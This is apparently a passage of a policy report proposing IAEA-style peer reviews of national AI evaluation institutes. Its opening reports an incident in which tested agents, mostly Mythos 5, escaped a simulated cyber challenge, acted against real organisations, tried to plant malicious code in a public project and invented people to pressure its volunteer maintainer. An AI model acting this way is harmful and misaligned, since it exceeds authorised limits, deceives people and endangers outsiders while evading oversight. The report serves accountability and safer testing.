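Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents (models that work through long tasks by themselves) that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had set seven models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network and run it 122 times. In ten runs, agents left the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions in total. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. A human reviewer caught the code and refused it. The institute found no resulting harm.

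The average over all the runs doesn't show how much the models differed. Nine of the ten out-of-bounds runs involved Mythos 5. The institute ran this model 43 times, so it went out of bounds in about a fifth of its attempts.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. Both were common practice, because testers want to know what a model could do in the hands of a capable attacker. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the challenge appear unsolvable within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

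AISI responded well, stopping all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but the activity had started up to three days earlier. The institute had no system for monitoring this kind of test as it ran, so the alert came from its general security monitoring, which detected unusual traffic.

The institute also admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Few organisations had better evidence that the decision was going out of date. In May the institute had published tests of how long a cyber task the leading models could reliably complete. Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that this length had doubled every five months since late 2024 and that the newest models were well ahead of the trend. Yet the institute's staff ran the July test with precautions suited to weaker models.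 An IRRS team would look for the procedure that should have linked the institute's test results to its precautions, such as a rule that it must reconsider its precautions whenever the results pass a certain level.

The institute was unusually open after the incident. It informed the owner of the website that hosts the software project, contacted others affected, and published a technical report. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October the institute had introduced tighter internet controls, live monitoring and checks on the design of each test, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and was resuming most of its work.

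Three weeks later the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the test in simulation. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

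The institute disclosed more than many nuclear regulators do about their own mistakes. But it also wrote the account of its own failure, chose the remedies and decided when they were good enough to start again, which in IRRS terms means the host closed its own findings. The later study examines why the model misbehaved, which is the institute's speciality, but not why its managers had left an old risk decision in place. The incident report also describes the institute as a capable organisation with strong safety practices. That may be true, but in the most serious case the last barrier was a stranger who read the code carefully.

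The institute announced that it intended to have METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, conduct an independent review. METR has a lot of experience with this kind of work, though it has had security incidents of its own. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. Its review could establish what happened in the July incident, but would not cover the institute's powers, budget or place in government.

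Other evaluators have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic traced four further incidents to tests that one outside partner had built. The tests told the model that it had no internet access when, because of a configuration error, it did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that the access was intentional in the British case, but the distinction makes little difference to someone whose computer is under attack. A nuclear regulator rarely endangers the public directly, because it does not run reactors. But an AI evaluation body runs the models it tests, often with their safeguards off, so it needs some of the scrutiny that the IAEA gives to operators.

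### What is there to review without legal powers?

Three of the five core processes of a nuclear regulator (authorisation, inspection and enforcement) have no real counterpart in most AI institutes. Reviewers could still examine a good deal:

- whether the institute has enough specialists, and enough money to keep them
- how it secures its tests, and who can refuse to approve a risky one
- what its agreements with companies allow, how long before release it receives a model, and whether a company has ever turned it down
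- whether it can publish a result that the company or the minister dislikes
- what happened after it last warned someone about a model

The last of these would probably teach a review team the most, because an evaluator can do excellent technical work that changes nothing. A reviewer could pick two or three serious warnings and follow each one from the test to the company and the ministry, asking what anyone did about it. The IRRS has no exact equivalent of this exercise, but it would have improved the 2007 review of Japan.

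A review of a country's AI institute alone would miss the largest gaps. ICAO's auditors leave out questions that do not apply to a state. If a team treated enforcement as not applicable to the British institute, it could give the institute a very favorable report without mentioning that nobody in the country can stop the release of a dangerous model. In China, a team that visited only the association would learn almost nothing about how the government controls AI, because the internet regulator does that. A review of South Korea's institute would likewise leave out the ministry.

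It would therefore be better to review the state, with the institute as the main host. GSR Part 1 already sets requirements for both the government and the regulator. An AI institute told to "obtain stronger access to models" could do little about it alone, just as NISA could do little alone about Japan's inspection law.

Reviewing the state requires more ministries to agree and answer questions, and a government may be reluctant to invite foreigners to comment on whether it should regulate an industry it hopes to attract. Britain is already debating whether to regulate AI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A government that has not decided whether to regulate could reasonably object to a finding that it should, at least until an agreed standard supports that finding.

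A first AI mission could have a limited scope, as the 2010 mission to the United States did. It might cover only the testing of the most advanced models, but include every public body involved. In Britain, those would be the AI Security Institute, the Cabinet Office and the National Cyber Security Centre. In the EU, the mission would mainly review the AI Office, because only the Commission supervises general-purpose models. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules, so a wider review would have to examine how well they coordinate with the AI Office. Poor coordination was a problem between Romania's nuclear regulator and its health ministry.

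## What would an AI review measure against?

An IRRS team may make a recommendation only if it can cite a written IAEA safety requirement, which governments have already approved through the IAEA's Board of Governors. AI evaluation bodies have no equivalent of GSR Part 1. If a foreign team told the British government to give its AI Security Institute a legal right to test models before release, the government could correctly reply that this was only the team's preference, because no internationally agreed text requires it.

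The IAEA also wants recommendations to be specific, realistic and likely to bring tangible improvements, which is difficult if a team has only general principles to cite. Suggestions need only a guide or an international commitment behind them, so a first AI review team could work from existing documents if it made only suggestions. But countries can easily neglect suggestions, as Japan did with the 2007 advice on severe accidents.

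### Standards for companies

The European Commission published the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers developers of the most capable models, who promise to assess severe risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the chapter also requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. This means a result should reflect the model's ability rather than a flaw in the test, hold under realistic conditions and be repeatable by another evaluator.

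A team visiting the EU's AI Office could use the code to list what the office should check in companies, and then ask for records of those checks. But because the code is written for companies, it doesn't cover how many engineers the office needs or how to separate it from officials who promote European AI.

The Hiroshima Process has the same limitation. The G7 agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and the OECD launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies answer a questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Reviewers could compare a company's answers with what the host's institute found when it tested that company's models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists the Hiroshima Process among international efforts that many researchers consider insufficient,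 and notes that many such initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to describing an institution. Two private standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, published it in 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires a management system for AI, with a policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits, and commercial auditors certify organisations that comply. An AI evaluation body could seek certification, but the standard does not cover whether the body's powers and budget are adequate. An institute with excellent procedures could probably pass even if no company let it test an unreleased model. Ireland's radiation regulators received a finding about a missing procedure despite certification.

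### Standards for laboratories and tests

Much of what AI institutes do resembles the work of a testing laboratory, such as one that measures lead in drinking water. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for such laboratories, requires them to protect their judgment from commercial and other pressures, employ competent people, show that their methods suit their purpose, and keep records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. Where possible, they must also compare their results with those of other laboratories. These requirements cover a good part of what reviewers would want to know about an AI institute's testing.

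The standard is less useful on two points. Accreditors usually assess a laboratory's competence in particular methods. A method for measuring lead can last for decades, but an AI institute may have to abandon a test within months because every new model passes it. A laboratory can also comply fully while testing only the samples that customers choose to send, so an AI institute could comply while testing only the models that companies choose to show it.

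The institutes have started to write their own standards, beginning with the network's guidance on automated evaluation, which its ten members finished in July 2026. It advises evaluators to decide what to measure before they begin, keep full logs, report the uncertainty of results, and check automated graders against human judgment. It also advises them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, and describes failure to do so as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. A reviewer could read the logs of a recent test and find out in an afternoon whether the staff had followed this rule.

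The guidance leaves out much of the most important testing, including tests of AI agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. It would therefore not have covered the British institute's cybersecurity test of July 2026, in which agents attacked outsiders. It does advise evaluators to disable internet access where a test does not need it, but the reason it gives is that models might look up the answers.

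The network's members also disagree or are undecided about some basic matters. In February 2026, AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points of agreement, including that evaluators should report uncertainty and consider different languages. The open questions included what evaluators should keep secret and how they should test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it. NIST (2026), the American standards agency that houses CAISI, called this consensus "preliminary" and said that CAISI would keep advocating for US interests in the network. The network's document builds on NIST's own draft guidance. When NIST announced that guidance, it wrote that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

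Another candidate, AEF-1, deals directly with independence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes it as a standard for individual evaluations by outsiders. The evaluator needs sufficient access to the model, enough time and computing power, and freedom to choose the scope, analyse the results and present them, and must be open about its methods. Adan and colleagues applied AEF-1 to eight evaluations in which African researchers took part as evaluators, and found that none documented all the minimum conditions for those researchers. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would.

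AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time, so an institute could meet it for one evaluation and lose its access before the next. Adan and colleagues argue that independence also depends on being able to run and repeat tests and on an institution that lasts. A standard for institutions would have to cover both whether an institute has its own computers and whether it can publish without a company's permission, since it could have either one without the other.

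Reviewers could assemble a reasonable description of good testing from ISO/IEC 17025, AEF-1 and the network's guidance. None of these documents covers the legal backing, funding or protection from political pressure that a government should give its institute. GSR Part 1 is a better starting point for that.

### Five nuclear requirements rewritten for AI

The table adapts five requirements from GSR Part 1 to an AI evaluation body. The wording is illustrative, and no government or institute has agreed to it.

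| Demand | Illustrative requirement | Evidence a reviewer would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The government shall give the body the legal right to obtain the models and information it needs to assess serious risks. | The law; the last request that a developer refused or delayed, and what happened next |
| Independence | The government shall ensure that the body can choose its tests and report the results without pressure from developers or from officials who promote AI. | Drafts of a critical report before and after a company or ministry commented; rules for staff who move to or from developers |
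| Resources | The government shall provide staff, money and computing power in proportion to the number and capability of the models the body must assess. | Vacancies; the budget for the coming years; tests that staff wanted to run but could not |
| Competence | The body shall have enough expertise of its own to design tests and to judge results from developers and contractors. | Staff qualifications; an old test that a reviewer asks the staff to repeat from their records; comparisons with other institutes |
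| Inspection | The body shall examine models and developers' safeguards both regularly and after incidents, sometimes without notice. | The inspection plan; records of recent visits and tests; faults found and proof that the developer corrected them |

The requirement on resources applies to AI institutes with little change, except that computing power matters as much as staff. An AI institute has to run the model, sometimes thousands of times, while a nuclear regulator can check many safety arguments on paper. A reviewer could use the list of abandoned tests to see how a shortage affected the institute's work, which IRRS teams often cannot establish for nuclear regulators.

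An AI review could also assess competence, but reviewers would have less experience to draw on. GSR Part 1 can use words such as "sufficient" because nuclear regulators have decades of shared practice. The oldest AI institute was founded in November 2023, so two reviewers might reasonably disagree about how many specialists in biological weapons it needs.

Reviewers would also have to be careful about what they expect from a competent institute. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti therefore recommends tests whose results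 would clearly persuade policymakers to act. According to AISI, France's institute similarly advises evaluators with limited resources to know whose decision a test will inform and which results would change it. Reviewers could check this by asking whether the staff wrote down, before a test, what result would make them warn a minister.

The criterion of independence also applies to AI regulators, who face additional pressure from developers. Reviewers could check for it in an institute's publication rules, among other places. When METR assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company could redact non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A standard could require public institutes to have at least the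 same disclosure rights.

The requirement on authority works in the EU, where the AI Act gives the Commission power to demand information and access. In Britain, Japan or Canada, a team would have to report that the host does not meet it. That finding would be accurate, but each government already knows it. A government that deliberately chose voluntary cooperation would also be unlikely to agree to the standard. A weaker version might require the government only to publish a policy on access to models, but this would be too easy to meet, since Britain once satisfied an IRRS team with a booklet.

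It might be better to specify the result and leave the means to the government: "The government shall ensure that the body can test every model above a published level of capability early enough to influence its release." Voluntary agreements would meet this requirement for as long as companies honoured them. Suppose dates that both sides could check showed that an institute had received two of the year's five most capable models only after their release. The review team could then recommend that "the government should secure earlier access, by agreement or by law".

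A body with no powers most clearly fails the requirement on inspection, because it cannot arrive at a company unannounced or order the company to correct a fault. It can still test any publicly available model without asking, an option that a nuclear regulator lacks. But Adan and colleagues point out that evaluators without access to unreleased models produce their evidence after the developer has decided to release the model. These evaluators also see only the model's answers, and some questions require access to its internal workings.

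After the British incident, an AI standard would need a requirement for the safety of the body's own tests, but GSR Part 1 has none to adapt. The standard might require the body to contain the models it tests, monitor them while they run, and base its precautions on their measured abilities. Reviewers could ask when the body last reconsidered those precautions and which test result prompted it to do so.

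### Comparing institutes on the same model

Reviewers could check an AI institute's technical judgments more directly than an IRRS team can check a nuclear regulator's. Several institutes can test the same model and compare results, much as laboratories do in proficiency tests.

In a proficiency test, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, say bottles of water with a known amount of lead. Each laboratory measures its sample without knowing the others' results. The organiser then calculates how far each result lies from the reference value:

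z = (laboratory's result − reference value) ÷ allowed standard deviation

Organisers usually accept a z-score between −2 and 2 and treat a score of 3 or more in either direction as a failure. The IAEA runs such tests for laboratories that measure environmental radioactivity. All participants measure the same thing, so the IAEA's objection to comparing countries by their number of IRRS findings does not apply here.

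Suppose the reference value for a model's success rate on a set of programming tasks is 60 per cent, with an allowed standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An institute that reports 48 per cent would have a z-score of −2.4, low enough for an organiser to ask for an explanation. The low result may be due to chance. If two equally good institutes each tested the model on 100 different tasks drawn at random, their results would fall within about 14 points of each other in 95 per cent of cases. Using the same tasks and repeating each one several times would reduce this variation.

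The institutes must also be sure that they are testing the same version of a model. According to the network's guidance, cloud providers may run a model in different ways, making one version noticeably less capable than another. An organiser could avoid this by giving every institute the same copy of a downloadable model.

Setting the reference value is the hardest problem. A chemist can add a known amount of lead to water, but nobody knows a model's true ability in advance. The average of all the institutes' results is a poor substitute. If one institute gives the model better tools and clearer instructions, it may find an ability that the others missed, and a comparison with the average would count its better work as an error. A high score can also be wrong, because models sometimes find the answers in the test environment. The organiser would have to read the logs of unusually high and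 low results before deciding who was right. It could also create a test with a known answer by training a model to have a particular hidden fault and seeing which institutes found it.

### What the joint tests have shown

The network has published three joint testing exercises, and none was a full proficiency test. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first, a pilot in November 2024, on a model that Meta had made available for download. They found that small differences in method could affect the results.

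The exercise of February 2025 examined whether models follow safety rules in English and nine other languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), gives separate findings on how well the models' safeguards worked, the quality of their refusals and the effectiveness of the evaluators. In Kiswahili, for example, models sometimes gave a disclaimer and then part of the harmful instructions anyway.

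Adan and colleagues found that Singapore ran this exercise's tests for all ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for human annotators and led the analysis. Institutes in other countries contributed translations, annotations and knowledge of their languages. The results are therefore evidence about the models and Singapore's method, but they show little about whether Kenya's or Canada's institute could test a model alone. Australia also ran independent tests, which is closer to what a proficiency test requires.

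The exercise of July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. According to AISI, its main purpose was to improve the tests and work towards common practices. More institutes ran models this time. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests. The full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), includes extra analysis of variations in the prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines for the cybersecurity tests. This analysis is valuable to a reviewer because an institute that overlooked such a bug might blame the model for an error in the test.

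Automated grading was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had written new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Adan and colleagues found that the lead institute ran them and that the scoring used the lead's tools. The researchers coded the roles of all ten members across the three exercises and found no record that Kenya or Canada ran a model in any of them. The documents do not show whether the two countries wanted to, and a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada is rich.

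For a peer review, each institute would have to run the whole test itself and submit its result before seeing anyone else's. Reviewers would then have good evidence about competence, one of the five requirements, at least for the abilities tested. They would still need interviews and documents to judge independence, because a minister could stop even a competent institute from publishing its results.

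Institutes could not share every test. A set of questions about making a pathogen could itself be dangerous, and companies may not let an institute pass an unreleased model to foreign colleagues. According to AISI, Canada's institute has argued for being open about methods while keeping sensitive data of this kind secret. A proficiency test on harmless tasks with an older model would avoid both problems, but it might be a poor measure of an institute's skill with the newest and most dangerous systems.

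### How long a standard would last

The requirements in the table could last for years. An institute needs money and freedom from pressure whether it tests chatbots or agents, and the IAEA has used the current version of GSR Part 1 since 2016. Detailed testing rules would go out of date much faster. The network was founded in November 2024 and took 20 months to finish its first guidance. That guidance excludes agents, even though the members had tested agents together a year earlier. They plan to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

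Numerical thresholds go out of date even faster. Many proposals for regulating AI apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less computing power, so the threshold has to keep changing. Scholefield and colleagues cite one proposal to review the threshold at least once a year and another to revise it as often as every couple of months.

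The IAEA's three tiers offer a way to handle this. A short set of requirements could oblige an institute to keep its methods current and retire tests that no longer distinguish between models. Separate guides could describe the methods. The network could update the guides every year, and governments would rarely have to renegotiate the requirements.

Speed depends partly on who writes the standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief, compares three possible groups of countries. Like-minded governments could react quickly and would have plenty of expertise, but their standards would have little legitimacy elsewhere. The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC includes a much broader range of countries, but it is slow, typically revises its standards every five years and charges for most of them. A group of the United States,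 its partners and China would fall between the two on speed and legitimacy.

The network of institutes, which includes neither China nor India, resembles the like-minded group. Its members could probably agree on requirements for one another sooner than any global body could. If they later wanted to review China's arrangements, they would have to persuade China to accept a standard it did not help write.

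### How often a team would need to return

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic suggests that the IRRS cycle, with ten years between full missions and a follow-up after two to four years, would be far too slow for AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

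The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders will find it hard to check the conclusion.

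The uncertainty matters little for the choice of a review cycle, because a ten-year interval would have been too long even at the earlier pace. Ten years before METR's report, nobody had built a GPT model and no government had an AI safety institute. Ten years would bring as much progress as fourteen did before if the pace is 1.4 times as fast, and as much as twenty did if it has doubled.

The intervals before a follow-up visit seem almost as long. If the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow about 28-fold in two years and nearly 800-fold in four. Nobody can safely project the trend that far, but precautions that suited the models at the first visit could be useless by the second. The preparation is also too slow, because task length would more than triple at that rate during a nine-month self-assessment, and part of the host's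 account would be out of date before the team arrived.

Testing itself may also become harder, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's review of public models' ability to help with AI research. A reviewer who approved an institute's test methods one year could not assume that they would still work the next.

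Institutions are not entirely stable either. A report from spring 2026 on the independence of the British or American institute would already need revision after the upheavals around both in the second half of that year.

The review of the institution should probably be separate from the check on its tests. A full visit every three years could examine the government's and the institute's arrangements, with a follow-up after one year. Institutes could compare their test results on a common model every six months. A serious incident, a new law or a sharp rise in models' abilities should prompt an earlier visit. These intervals are a judgment, and the first few missions might show that they are wrong.

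More frequent reviews would also cost more, and small institutes have few people to spare from testing. Some findings, such as the shortage of radiation inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, would not change between visits. For findings that depend on a budget or a new law, a short public progress report each year would probably be enough. Reviewers could then use their visits only to check things that change with the models, such as whether the institute's containment would hold the newest model.

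## Who would carry out an AI review, and what could they see?

A review every three years would need an organisation to run it and enough qualified reviewers. Hosts would also have to show the reviewers material normally kept secret. Researchers and governments have proposed many international AI bodies since 2023, but many of these would check AI companies or their computers, and none seems to be modelled on the IRRS.

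### What the existing proposals would check

Calls for an "IAEA for AI" became common in mid-2023, when academics, companies and public figures such as UN Secretary-General António Guterres took up the idea. Many of the plans that followed copy the IAEA's safeguards inspections.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an agency to monitor the companies that train the largest models and the data centres they use. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a late response might mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run. Inspectors might later visit the data centres. Countries could not import the most advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.

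In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses. Krawec considers a public database of news, patents and company announcements one of the easiest to copy, because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre would be much harder, because some authority would have to compel companies to provide it.

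Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty that would let a network of AI safety institutes audit the developers of the largest models and pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Governments would then have good reason to ask whether foreign institutes with that power were competent and independent, and a peer review could help to answer that.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) rank ways of monitoring countries by how intrusive they are. Countries could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An international body could check national rules and their enforcement, as ICAO and FATF do, or it could inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues warn that governments will find more intrusive monitoring harder to agree on. A voluntary peer review would fall between self-reporting and an ICAO audit.

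*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. It would examine whether a country had put international standards into law and could enforce them. Participating countries would refuse imports of products that use AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation provides a precedent, as the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can ban the airlines of those that do not.

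The IAEA leaves nuclear safety to national regulators, and its inspectors have a right of entry only for safeguards. Trager and colleagues blur this distinction between safety and safeguards when they contrast their plan with an IAEA-style body on the grounds that national regulators, not international inspectors, would deal with companies. Belfield also blurs it by describing safeguards as a check on the safety of power plants. The plan by Trager and colleagues differs from the IRRS mainly in its certificate and trade penalties. These would give governments a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to hide weaknesses. They would also require countries to agree on standards first, whereas a voluntary review could start with a few willing hosts.

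The closest thing to a peer-review proposal comes from Heim and colleagues. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they see FATF's peer reviews as a possible model for coordinating the oversight of AI computing power without a formal treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some concern international agencies and others domestic safety regulation, but Hatz describes no proposal for a review of national regulators by their peers.

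This gap may exist partly because researchers have looked for new institutions. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, for example, sorts proposals for them into seven models. The IRRS is easy to miss in such a search because it is a service of an existing agency. An obscure proposal for an AI version may exist, but the idea has had little discussion.

### The case against the nuclear comparison

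Critics point out that nuclear material is physical and measurable, while a finished AI model is a file that people can copy. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology has uses across the whole economy and changes faster than international institutions can. Governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons. The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its own rules.

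Belfield replies that the main governments already agree that advanced AI could threaten national security, and that tests of new models will supply more evidence. He also argues that developers need huge data centres to train the leading models, which makes training easier to monitor than the finished model file. Here he assumes that the best models will keep needing the largest training runs, and he accepts that better algorithms could weaken the argument.

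Several of the criticisms matter less for peer reviews than for inspections. Reviewers visit a government office that has invited them, so they do not have to find a hidden model. The IAEA's trouble with enforcement is also irrelevant, since a peer review has no sanctions to enforce.

The disagreement about risk is a more serious problem. If governments cannot agree which abilities of a model are dangerous, reviewers will struggle to judge whether an institute has enough people to look for them. The power of companies matters too, because a reviewer could fault an institute for learning too little about a model when the company had refused to tell it more.

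Nuclear regulators also benefit when regulators abroad do their jobs well, because a serious reactor accident damages public support for nuclear power in many countries. The IAEA's reviews of regulators began three years after the Chernobyl accident. AI institutes may lack this shared interest. AI accidents could also cross borders, but a government that wants its own companies to lead might welcome strict rules that hold back a rival's companies.

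Hatz gives the Baruch Plan as an example of what such rivalry can do. Under this 1946 US proposal, an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could see an AI review the same way if only American allies wrote the standard and chose the reviewers.

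Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show what to avoid. The IRRS provides several such lessons, especially in its 2007 review of Japan.

### Which organisation could run it?

| Possible host | Current work | Strength | Members | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI institutes | Joint tests and guidance on evaluation | Members test advanced models | Ten, without China or India | Small group with a technical mandate |
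| OECD | Company reporting under the Hiroshima Process | Experience of reviews between governments | Mostly rich democracies, without China | Little experience of testing models |
| UN | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Broad legitimacy | Open to every country | Slow and exposed to political disputes |

The network of institutes has the most relevant technical knowledge. Governments founded it as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

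The network's main work is testing, as its new name suggests. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* describes the early institutes' work as research, standards and cooperation. Judging another country's laws and budget would go well beyond that, and the institutes would need their governments' approval. Hosts might also distrust American reviewers, because the American institute says it aims to promote US interests in the network.

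The OECD has the opposite strengths. Its members have long reviewed one another's economic policies and foreign aid, so its staff know how to organise a visit and negotiate the wording of a critical report. The OECD would have to borrow people who can judge tests of AI models, most likely from the network.

The UN has the widest membership. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported his suggestion that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. Reviewers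 could use those requirements as a standard if they covered national institutes as well as companies.

The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on common ways to evaluate and verify AI risks. He named nuclear energy as one of the technologies that had earned trust because governments held their makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives all countries the same evidence and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives each of them a voice.

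The scientific panel would be a poor choice to carry out reviews. Ho and colleagues recommend clearly separating scientists who assess AI from policymakers with national interests to defend. That separation would be hard to maintain if the panel also had to decide whether the American or Chinese authorities were doing their job. The Global Dialogue could be more useful, since hosts could present their reports there and answer questions, as governments do under the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

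The UN could also link reviews to its plans for helping poorer countries. The summit in Barbados called for more investment in their AI capacity, and participants proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models. A review could show a new institute and its donors whether the institute mainly lacked chips, specialists or legal powers. The prospect of funding would give hosts a reason to be frank.

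Political support for international oversight is uneven. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release, and for UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed the statement when it came out, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

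Fewer countries signed the Paris Call of 9 November, but companies signed it too. The signatories are six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China did not sign. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the call promises outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

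Some company leaders have asked for more international cooperation. At a Security Council meeting in September, OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most advanced models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Neither proposal would necessarily let foreign reviewers see how a company responded to an institute's warnings.

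The network is the best place to start, because it already has people who can judge the institutes' tests and it does not have to wait for a global agreement. If the first reviews went well, the OECD could provide permanent staff, and the UN could open the scheme to countries outside the network. Those countries would need a say in the standard before they joined.

### Finding the reviewers

The IAEA has difficulty finding reviewers even though it can ask regulators in dozens of countries, and many of those regulators are decades old. An AI review could at first draw reviewers from only ten network members, whose institutes are all young.

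The time required would be manageable. Suppose that every three years each of the ten members hosted eight reviewers for two weeks, and later three reviewers for a one-week follow-up. The visits would take about 63 weeks of reviewers' time a year across the network, or a little over six weeks per institute. Preparation might double that. The British institute could probably spare the people, but a much smaller one might have to stop some of its own testing.

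Relevant experience is harder to find than time. Good AI evaluators can recognise a suspicious test result, but few have run an inspection programme or argued with a finance ministry about a budget. The organisers could fill this gap with people from nuclear regulators, aviation regulators and bank supervisors. Even without knowing how a language model works, a retired aviation regulator could notice that an inspection plan requires twice as many inspectors as the institute employs. Including outsiders would make the exercise less of a peer review, but they might be more willing to question habits that all AI institutes share.

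Conflicts of interest would be common because the institutes recruit from the companies whose models they test. A reviewer who used to work at OpenAI might have to judge how strictly the host had treated an OpenAI model. The organisers could ask reviewers to declare past employers, shares and job offers, and keep them away from the parts of the review that concern those companies. Banning everyone who has worked for an AI company would exclude too many of the best evaluators. Evaluators from nonprofits such as METR would need the same checks because they depend on companies for access to models.

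In such a small group, institutes might also go easy on one another because each will soon be a host itself. The organisers could ban direct exchanges, so that if Japan's institute reviews Canada's, Canada's cannot review Japan's in the same three years. Every team could then draw on four other institutes, but not five. Ten members form 45 pairs, and the ban would allow only one review per pair in each cycle. A full cycle would need 40 pairs with four institutes per team, and 50 with five.

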